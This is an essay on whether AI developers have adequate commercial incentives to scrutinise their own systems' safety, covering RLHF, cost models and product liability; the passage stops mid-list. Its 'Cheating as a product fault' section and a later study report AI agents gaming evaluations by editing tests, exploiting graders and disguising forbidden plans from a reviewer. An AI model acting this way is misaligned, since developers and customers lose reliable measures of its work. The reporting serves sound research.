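# Whether AI companies have adequate incentives to check the safety of their own systems

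## What the question asks and what would count as adequate

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems examine them for ways they could cause harm. They test a model before release, monitor how customers use it afterwards, review incidents, and have people attack it to find weak points, which is called red-teaming. They also do safety research, which aims to make AI systems less harmful or more faithful to what people intend. All of this counts as internal safety scrutiny. External scrutiny is the same kind of examination by people the developer does not employ, such as academics and independent auditors. Much of the internal work is voluntary, so how much of it a company does depends heavily on what the company expects to gain or lose by it.

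In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a paper mainly about computing power, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) briefly ask whether companies gain enough from checking the safety of their own systems. In the early 2010s, academic labs built around 65% of the machine-learning models that used the most computation for their time. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, largely because they lacked money and engineers. If outsiders can no longer build or inspect the largest models, more of the checking falls to the companies.

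Besiroglu and colleagues grant that companies can have "substantial incentives" to check the safety of their own systems. A developer that knows where its model fails can build a more useful one, and they cite two OpenAI posts on how safety work and better models can go together. They also expect a company's checks to cover more than a university's, because the company sees how its system behaves with large numbers of users.

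They then doubt that this is enough, for four reasons. Consumers do not understand the risks of AI, which are unusually hard to understand, so the usual market reward for a safe product is weak. Regulators understand the risks little better, so they find it difficult to write and enforce safety rules. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are spread across many people, and a company that rushes a release may never be affected by them. Finally, companies may gain extra by releasing before their competitors (a first-mover advantage), which rewards speed over slow evaluation.

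The passage measures none of these four things and limits its claim to "at least" the near future. Later assessments have not settled the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, says that market dynamics may leave companies with too little reason to reduce risks, especially where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that a risky release could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, which over the long run might give companies more reason for care than short-term competition suggests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". But ensuring safety is a stricter standard than the one Besiroglu and colleagues set. Even a company with perfect incentives would leave some risk in place,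 because further checks would eventually cost more than the harm they prevent.

*Alignment* means making a model act as its users or developers intend. One method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the outputs they rated higher. People will pay for a model that does what they ask, so RLHF is a natural example for anyone who thinks safety is profitable. But it still needs checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that too much optimisation for human approval can make a model flatter or deceive, and users who are flattered may not complain.

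An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, that person is harmed but may never have dealt with the developer. *Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is one way to shift such a cost back to the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing law can do this for general-purpose AI, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

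### Finding out, fixing, and disclosing or holding back

Scrutiny means that a company finds out how its system can cause harm, fixes what it has found, and discloses the finding or holds back the release. A company can have good reason to do one of these without having any good reason to do the next.

A company that checks the safety of its systems gains knowledge it can keep to itself and build on. Checking takes staff, time and computing power. It can also create legal risk, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes for research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. If a company demonstrably knew how its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong.

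Developers have the strongest commercial incentive to fix faults that hurt their customers. If a coding assistant deletes its users' files, the developer will lose those users. The incentive is weaker when the assistant helps a user harass a stranger, because the stranger is not a customer and the fix may even annoy the paying user.

Disclosing a fault mostly benefits others, namely users, regulators, and rival developers whose systems have the same fault. Besiroglu and colleagues think companies may be reluctant to publish work on their own models' flaws, because doing so could give away intellectual property or harm their reputation and market position. Their data on openness cover code rather than safety findings. In 94 papers on new models from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and the estimated rate for all-industry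 teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

A case from outside AI shows more clearly the difference between finding a risk and disclosing it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) draws on leaked documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which show that staff worried as early as 2017 that children were lying about their age to use virtual-reality products meant for older people. Four Meta staffers gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children. If they are right, Meta studied the risks competently, but the public learned of the research only through a leak. The paper concludes that technology companies "routinely" behave this way. Leaks cannot establish that, because they come from cases in which someone had something to expose.

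Holding back a release is the most expensive of these choices, and it affects how much a company gains from testing. Suppose a test reveals a 1% chance of a $10bn harm, and fixing the fault would delay the release and cost the company $30m in lost business. The expected harm is $100m, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But a company that expects to bear a tenth of that harm weighs $10m against $30m and releases the system. If it can foresee that it will release whatever the test shows, it has much less reason to run the test.

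### A measure of adequacy

An incentive is adequate here if the private reward is large enough that a self-interested company would scrutinize its systems about as much as is worthwhile for society as a whole. Even a substantial incentive can fall well short of this. The benchmark is standard in the economics of product safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that companies should invest the socially optimal amount in safety when markets function well and information about expected harm is perfect, but they doubt that AI meets those conditions.

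A small calculation makes the definition concrete. It is an illustration in round numbers, none of which is an estimate of any real risk.

A company spends x on scrutiny, including the repair of what it finds. If it spends nothing, there is a chance p₀ of a harm that costs H. Spending lowers the chance to p₀·exp(−x/c), where c is the sum that brings it down to about 37% of its starting value; each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The company bears a share s of the harm, through lost custom and legal damages for instance, and other people bear the rest. Each dollar of scrutiny also earns back v dollars through a better product. The company's expected cost is therefore:

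(1 − v)·x + s·p₀·H·exp(−x/c)

A dollar of scrutiny costs the company 1 − v once the product payoff has come in. It pays to go on until the next dollar saves only that much in expected harm, which happens at:

x* = c·ln( s·p₀·H / (c(1 − v)) )

If the result is negative, the company spends nothing. The best spending for society follows from the same formula with s = 1, because society bears all of the harm. With p₀ = 1%, H = $10bn and c = $10m, the results are these:

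| Company's share of the harm | Product payoff per dollar | Company spends | Best for society | Chance of harm left by the company | Chance of harm at society's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | $23.0m | $23.0m | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| A tenth | None | $0 | $23.0m | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| A tenth | $0.50 | $6.9m | $30.0m | 0.50% | 0.05% |

The company that bears all of the harm spends the socially best amount on checking, even with no regulator and no payoff from a better product. Under the same conditions, the company that bears a tenth of the harm spends nothing, although the danger is the same and checking works just as well. If each dollar spent on checking returns 50 cents through a better product, this company spends $6.9m. But the payoff also lowers the net cost of checking for society, so the socially best amount rises to $30.0m. The gap between the company's spending and the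 socially best amount is c·ln(1/s), or $23.0m, with or without the payoff. In both cases the company leaves ten times as much risk in place as would be best.

So a product payoff raises scrutiny without closing the gap. It still cuts the loss from too little checking, counting net spending and expected harm together, from about $67m to about $33m. For the payoff alone to raise the company's spending to $23.0m, v would have to reach 0.9, and by then the best amount for society would be $46.1m. Once v reaches 1, the formula no longer applies because scrutiny pays for itself, and the company keeps spending until the payoff per dollar drops. An optimist about company incentives has to believe that much of the needed scrutiny pays for itself in this way.

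One reason to be wary of that belief is that the calculation assigns a single v to all scrutiny, whereas a real company can choose the checks that improve its product and skip those that only protect outsiders. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts corporate incentives into reputation, regulation and usefulness, and finds all three weak for model-organisms research. Such research is unlikely to improve a company's reputation much in the near term, it might prompt new rules, and its simplified models offer little insight into making products more useful.

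The result also assumes that v is new value, not business taken from rivals. If the 50 cents comes entirely from customers who switch from an equally good competitor, the company still spends $6.9m, but society gains nothing from the switch. The socially best amount therefore stays at $23.0m, and the gap shrinks to $16.1m. With 90 cents of such business per dollar, the gap would vanish. Competition over safety can therefore help if customers can see the difference. However, in the game-theoretic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the provider that develops the underlying AI model may still underinvest because it does not capture the full surplus from its safety work.

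The four doubts raised by Besiroglu and colleagues affect different parts of the formula. Customers will not pay more for a safer model if they cannot tell it from a riskier one, so v stays low. Regulators who do not understand the risks cannot easily charge a company for them, and victims of a diffuse harm rarely can either, so s stays low. The advantage of being first raises the cost of checking. If every dollar spent on checking also costs the company 50 cents in lost lead, that cancels a product payoff of 50 cents, and the company that bears a tenth of the harm is back at zero.

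The cost of a safety test, x, includes more than salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, so any chips used for safety must be taken from the other two. Gan's reference scenario assumes that 5% go to safety. If a lab is short of chips, x also includes the revenue lost from customers it could have served with the chips used for the test.

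Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The same ceiling holds in the illustration when v is zero, but its size depends on whose losses are counted. Counting the whole expected harm of $100m gives a ceiling of about $37m. A company that bears a tenth of that harm and counts only its own losses would correctly calculate a ceiling of about $3.7m, however cheap and effective the checks are.

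At least one paper has seriously tried to put realistic numbers on the social side of the comparison. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also assumes that risk falls exponentially with spending, but only down to a floor that no amount of money can lower. If the risk of human extinction over the next decade is 1%, half of that risk is removable, and a life is valued at $10m, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best spending averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. The best spending for the company in the table is also zero, even though its risk is real and its checks work. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending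 now".

That evidence covers only extinction, and it concerns what society should want spent, whoever pays. It rests on guesses about the size of the risk, as Jones's wide range of inputs shows. A company setting its own budget has the same difficulty, because it does not know p₀ or H beforehand and learns about them mainly by checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about agents, arguing that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot know what its controls are worth or whether it is paying too much for them.

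## How safety research can make a model more useful

Besiroglu and colleagues support the optimistic half of their argument with two OpenAI posts that draw on the same product, InstructGPT. InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by retraining GPT-3, its large 2020 model, on human feedback. In January 2022 it became the default for developers building on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, announced the change and described it as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

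GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. As a result, the model made up facts, produced toxic text or ignored its instructions. These failures mattered to safety researchers because the model was not acting as people intended, and to customers because they made the product hard to use.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

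Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the full method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting potentially harmful outputs. Customers had submitted most of the prompts through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside software use the models.

Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

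Next came rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors put between four and nine model outputs in order from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so one prompt yields many comparisons. The researchers used these to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score r. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training reduces the average of:

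−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score the same, the reward model assigns each a 50% chance of being the one a contractor prefers. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The penalty is largest when the reward model scores the answer the contractor rejected far above the one the contractor preferred.

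The last step was reinforcement learning. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to earn higher scores. Nobody rated these answers by hand. But the reward model only approximates what contractors like, and a model trained too hard against it can find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the first-step model. In simplified form, the final version of InstructGPT maximises:

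score − β·(distance from the first-step model) + γ·(log-probability of GPT-3's original training text)

The weights β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. The third term deals with a side effect of the training, the alignment tax described below.

Ranking a model's outputs is also a way of checking them, since people read the outputs and mark down the bad ones. This catches faults that a rater can see in a single answer, but it is a poor way to find harms that appear only when thousands of people use the model, or that only an expert would recognise.

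### What improved and what did not

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put worked examples in its prompt, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

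Training InstructGPT also took little computation compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT, the demonstration step took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the original training. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the researchers' time. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the moment, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, a conclusion a company could reach without caring about safety.

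Contractors rather than customers judged the outputs, and some of these contractors had also produced the training data. The researchers therefore hired a second group who had produced none of it, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, but the results don't measure how much anyone would pay for the model.

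The results on safety are more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, most InstructGPT models showed a small but significant improvement, though the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3.

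InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Lowe and Leike add in a footnote that it was also no better at avoiding sexual or violent content, denigrating protected groups, or encouraging abuse, although such outputs were about equally rare in both models on the prompts customers sent.

The largest gains were in reducing faults that hurt the user. Invented facts in a summary make the product worse for the person who asked for it, while someone stereotyped by a biased output may never see it. A commercial incentive would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that commerce caused it, because a method built on raters' preferences would favour fixing visible faults whoever paid for it.

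In the paper's acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic version of that test overstated InstructGPT's gains. Neither co-wrote the paper. This matters for the question of who does the checking, because OpenAI had strong reasons to want a good model and still needed someone else to notice the problem.

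### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Lowe and Leike call this an *alignment tax*, meaning performance or money lost by making a model better aligned.

To reduce the loss in performance, the researchers added the third term in the formula above. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text and rewarded the model for continuing to predict it well. This removed most of the loss and barely changed the contractors' preferences. The new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but remained behind on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation.

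OpenAI cared about the tax because it might deter others from using alignment techniques. Lowe and Leike write that if these techniques make a model worse at tasks people value, they are "less likely to be adopted in practice". Ouyang and colleagues make the same point about any technique with a high tax. These researchers, writing from inside a company, are making a claim about incentives, which is that developers will adopt safety methods that are free or profitable and may not adopt costly ones. This was a sensible reason to look for methods with a low tax. It also means that the methods in commercial products have been selected partly for their low tax, so they tell us little about the tax of the methods that developers left out.

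InstructGPT had another drawback that language tests don't measure. A model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and warn that such models may make it easier to generate convincing misinformation or abusive content. Lowe and Leike propose training models to refuse certain instructions, which they describe as an open research problem. Unlike a better summary, a refusal denies paying customers something they asked for.

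### From a better product to a reason to look for faults

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (3 March 2022), by Miles Brundage, Katie Mayer and colleagues, reports that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT to the base GPT-3 models, but gives no figures. They prefer it because it stays on task, is less likely to be wrong or harmful, and does not need prompts full of examples to steer it. Some cruder safety measures were useful to customers too. OpenAI had limited how many requests a customer could send, in order to curb spam, and found that the limits also helped customers control their spending.

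Brundage and colleagues add in the same passage that these synergies "will not always occur", and they give two reasons. First, more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and align, which delays the developer's profits. Second, what is useful to a customer may be bad for society. Fully automated copywriting, for example, helps the person who needs copy but may fill the web with poor material. They say that OpenAI is committed to safety research even where it conflicts with commercial value. This is the company's promise about itself, and readers cannot use InstructGPT to test it because safety and commercial value did not conflict in that case.

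Much of the evidence in InstructGPT concerns the benefits of a new training method. Using it to show that scrutiny is useful to a company means assuming that looking for faults brings benefits too. Sometimes it does, as when OpenAI learned what to improve by finding that GPT-3 invented facts in 41% of certain answers. But the contractors would have liked InstructGPT just as much without the bias tests, which did not improve the product and gave the company an unflattering result.

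The same post contains a better example of scrutiny in the strict sense. OpenAI monitored how customers used GPT-3 and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse it. It had expected political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. University researchers could not easily have learned this, which supports the view that a developer is well placed to check its own system. The monitoring is less clearly a source of revenue, since the people OpenAI stopped were users of its service.

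Monitoring can also help the product by showing that a restriction does little for safety. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it feared long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. With such evidence, a company can drop a safeguard that annoys its customers and lose little safety, instead of having to keep it or guess at the effect of removing it.

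An average return on safety spending can hide the difference between work that improves the product and work that doesn't. Suppose the company from the earlier illustration, which bears a tenth of any harm, faces two equal risks instead of one. Each has an expected harm of $50m, and spending $5m on either reduces it to about 37% of its starting level. Work on the first risk also improves the product and returns 50 cents per dollar, while work on the second returns nothing. By the same formula, the company spends about $3.5m on the first risk and nothing on the second, although the best amount for society on the second alone would be $11.5m. The company can truthfully report that its safety spending earns back half its cost, but only because it spends nothing on the risk that offers no return.

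According to Brundage and colleagues, InstructGPT was "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" but by long-term problems of alignment. If so, commercial benefit cannot have been the incentive for the original work. OpenAI's motives may have changed later, however. Customers had an early version of InstructGPT by January 2021, a year before the announcement, and some of the training prompts came from people using that version.

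A company deciding whether to fund safety research has to account for the projects that might fail, so a successful project may later look like an obvious investment even though it was not one at the time. Suppose a company believes that one project in ten will return $1.50 for every dollar and the rest will return nothing. Its expected return is 15 cents per dollar. With that return, the company in the original illustration would spend about $1.6m on scrutiny, though about $24.7m would be best for society.

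Once OpenAI had shown that human feedback pleased customers, every developer had a commercial reason to use it, even without a concern for safety. Research done for other reasons can in this way make a practice permanently profitable. Developers still cannot be sure in advance that the next unproven idea will be profitable too.

### Whether this was safety research at all

Some critics accept that InstructGPT was useful but see it as capability research, work that makes models better at tasks in general, presented as safety research. If they are right, its profits show only that companies have an incentive to make better products.

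The argument became heated after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in late 2022. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, defended the early work on the method in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought that others would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway, and that safety research accounts for a small part of progress in capability.

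A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He guessed that this success was equivalent to about $10bn of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the success owed more to the convenient chat format, easy access, and the fact that most people had not noticed how good language models had become.

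The two sides had little evidence to argue over. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. Others pointed out that the two models' training data might also differ, which would make the comparison unreliable. The first critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF and called it economically unviable, but he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

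They came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Christiano accepted that a $10bn increase in AI investment might be plausible if the total in 2023 was between $200bn and $500bn, since the increase would then be 2 to 5%. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived perhaps one to four weeks later.

This disagreement weakens RLHF as evidence that the market rewards safety work. If Christiano is right, the commercial payoff from RLHF itself was modest, and if his critic is right, it was huge but hardly any company had pursued it. The critic noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capability-focused lab besides OpenAI and Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Neglect of such a large payoff would suggest that companies are bad at predicting which safety research will be profitable.

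Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the general suspicion statistically in *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and reduced the results to a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. They then checked whether higher-scoring models also did better on tests that researchers use to measure safety. In the table, 100% would mean that the safety test ranks the models exactly as the capability score does, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

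| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

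In a study by Ren and colleagues, scores on around half of the safety tests closely followed models' general capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. They also set out an argument that alignment in practice often means "business alignment", that is, matching a model to what people want from code completion or copy editing.

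OpenAI's own statements mix gains in capability with gains in safety. In a safety update for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its models had become much safer over time, and credited this partly to "building smarter models" and partly to targeted safety work. It said smarter models make fewer factual errors and are less likely to produce harmful content even when users try to get round the safeguards. The table shows the same pattern for misconceptions but not for safeguards, where the more capable models did slightly worse. The table covers different models, so OpenAI may still be right about its own.

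Defenders of alignment research have a good reply in the case of InstructGPT. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas Ouyang and colleagues changed the training of one model. Size cannot explain why a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat one more than a hundred times larger. Lowe and Leike also say that their method could teach GPT-3 little that was new and mostly brought out abilities it already had. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on a fixed model can separate safety from capability, but add that researchers have often stopped doing this once a test became popular.

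A model that invents fewer facts is safer for its users, whatever the research is called. For a company's incentives, the label matters less than the faults that remain, which are in the lower half of the table. A developer that builds the most capable model its customers will pay for should get better scores on ethics questions and common misconceptions without any special effort. The 2024 evidence suggests it would also get a more flattering model with more knowledge of dangerous biology. A company is least likely to fix these faults by accident, because making a model more capable does not fix them. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same study, recommends that safety researchers work on problems that larger models do not solve.

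### Cheating as a product fault

Since 2025, coding agents have provided a better example than InstructGPT of a fault that both worries safety researchers and annoys customers. These agents edit and run software, and developers often train and evaluate them by running automated tests on their code. An agent can then pass the tests without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

*Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of ordinary programming problems altered so that no legitimate solution can pass. Leading models often pass anyway, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognises the test cases. Some redefine what it means for two values to be equal, so that a wrong answer counts as right.

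Similar behaviour occurs in work closer to what businesses pay for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a software-repair agent that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then wrote a new file into the test directory anyway. Another agent fitted its repair to the visible tests, so the repair might fail in cases they did not cover. *Incident-Arena* (2026) counts restoring a system only temporarily, when the task calls for a lasting repair, as an attempt to exploit the check. In an earlier version of the study's tasks, one agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

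A customer who pays for a lasting repair and gets a temporary one has lost money, and may go to a competitor. Cheating by an agent also corrupts the developer's own measurements. If the agent can edit the evidence the developer uses to judge it, a higher score may mean only that the agent has become better at cheating. The company therefore has a reason to look for the fault before any customer complains. This is one of the few cases where looking for a fault, and not only fixing it, has a clear commercial use.

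The benefits may also reach people who aren't customers. *Truthgate* cites earlier research which found that reward hacks learned in real production coding environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour. A developer that removes cheating to satisfy the programmers who use its model may therefore also prevent worse misbehaviour. This is the optimists' best case, because the same fix helps both customers and the public.

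How much this incentive improves safety depends on how the company fixes the cheating. It could change the training so that the agent no longer gains by cheating, or it could block only the tricks that customers have noticed. Either would reduce complaints, and the second is probably quicker. Customers also have to discover the cheating before they can complain, which is harder when the agent has made the tests pass, because a failing test is the usual sign that something is wrong.

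### When repairs become cheap

The cost of fixing known faults may be falling quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. Two of the three were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they used as agents. The team chose ten faults, including reward hacking, flattery, deception and disclosing private information, and assigned five agents to each.

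Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours. To stop them from improving safety by making the model less capable, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each fault, they also kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

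The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

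An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. This excludes the cost of the chips for training and the work of building the tests.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten faults. Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit does not measure safety beyond those ten faults, so the result does not show that a company could replace its safety team with a similar automated process.

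Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. A company that uses agents to repair its models would still need to check the agents for cheating.

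Making faults cheaper to fix can give a company more reason to look for them. In the earlier example, a company released a system with a known fault because the company's own expected loss from the fault was $10m, while fixing it would have cost $30m in lost business. If automated research cut the cost of the fix and the delay to $5m, the company would fix the fault. The test would then be worth running, because the result could change what the company does.

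The company would still accept more risk than is best for society. Suppose each dollar spent on safety earns back 50 cents through a better product. In the first section's formula, this has the same effect on risk as halving c, the cost of bringing the risk down. The company's level of risk and society's best level both fall, but the company's is still ten times society's.

Repairing a fault cheaply also depends on someone having found it and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues note that their agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. One of their proposals is a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic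 test. Somebody would still have to look for the first examples, without knowing whether there was anything to find or whether a customer would care.

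## What customers notice and pay for

A company can earn money from customers' desire for a safer product only if those customers can tell how safe the product is. Economists worked out why for ordinary goods decades ago. The survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) lists a 1977 paper by Michael Spence on consumers' misperceptions among the early formal models, and Steven Shavell followed in 1980. The standard result is that sellers bear the cost of a risk through a lower price if buyers judge the risk correctly, but not if buyers underestimate it.

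### How informed buyers make a seller careful

If a chainsaw sells for $200 and will cost its average owner $150 in injuries, a buyer who knows this treats the saw as costing $350. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 safety guard that reduces accident losses by $100. With the guard, the saw costs $225 in the shop and $50 in injuries, or $275 in total. Even without action by a court or regulator, a seller that fits the guard can charge the full $25 for it and still win every informed customer from a seller that doesn't.

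Now suppose buyers believe the guard will save them only $15, when it would actually save each of them $100. The safer saw costs $25 more, so they buy the other one, and the seller that fitted the guard loses business.

Customers reward a precaution according to how much difference they think it makes. Someone who believes all chainsaws are very dangerous may refuse to buy one, which hurts every seller but gives none of them a reason to fit a guard. Similarly, someone who thinks all chatbots are equally unreliable won't pay extra for a reliable one.

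Customers who cannot see a risk protect themselves no better than strangers would. The formula from the first section shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose all of the harm falls on customers, who perceive half of it. The company then bears half of the harm through lost sales, so s is 0.5. It spends $16.1m on scrutiny when $23.0m would be best, and leaves twice as much risk in place as it should. If customers perceive only a tenth of the harm, the company spends nothing, as in the first section.

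One remedy is to make sellers pay afterwards for the harm their products cause. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, study buyers who underestimate their losses. They find that a producer that must pay for all harm from its defective products chooses the best accident probability, even if it has market power, though market power leads it to sell too little. Without this liability, a seller's incentive to make its product safe depends on what buyers believe about the risk. Sellers can influence those beliefs, and it may cost them less to make a product look safe than to reduce the risk.

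Buyers sometimes react strongly to danger. Polinsky and Shavell report that the market share of Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and ran a large coupon campaign, and the share recovered to 24%. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also earn money. Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars, apparently because they do well in crash tests.

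Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated without warning, although a later US study attributed the acceleration to driver error. Buyers were responding to a belief about the cars that may have been wrong.

Polinsky and Shavell chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often buyers punish a dangerous product. They expect a weaker response when the harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed, or hard to trace to the product. They also expect buyers to know more about widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those more closely. A popular chatbot gets plenty of this attention, which supports the optimists' view. But much of the harm that worries safety researchers is rare, delayed, or hard to trace, and publicity about a chatbot does little to reveal it.

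### A model with one provider and several deployers

Many people use a language model through another business, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. The agency is the deployer, and the company that developed the model is the provider. A traveller who gets bad advice about cancelling a booking will blame the agency. That complaint will influence the provider only if the agency loses money because of it and is then willing to pay the provider for a safer model.

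Tsoy analyses this chain with one provider and m competing deployers. The deployers bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines, and the provider bears none of it directly. Both can reduce accidents with *safety data*, examples used to train the model away from faults such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
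2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over a fee for access to the model.
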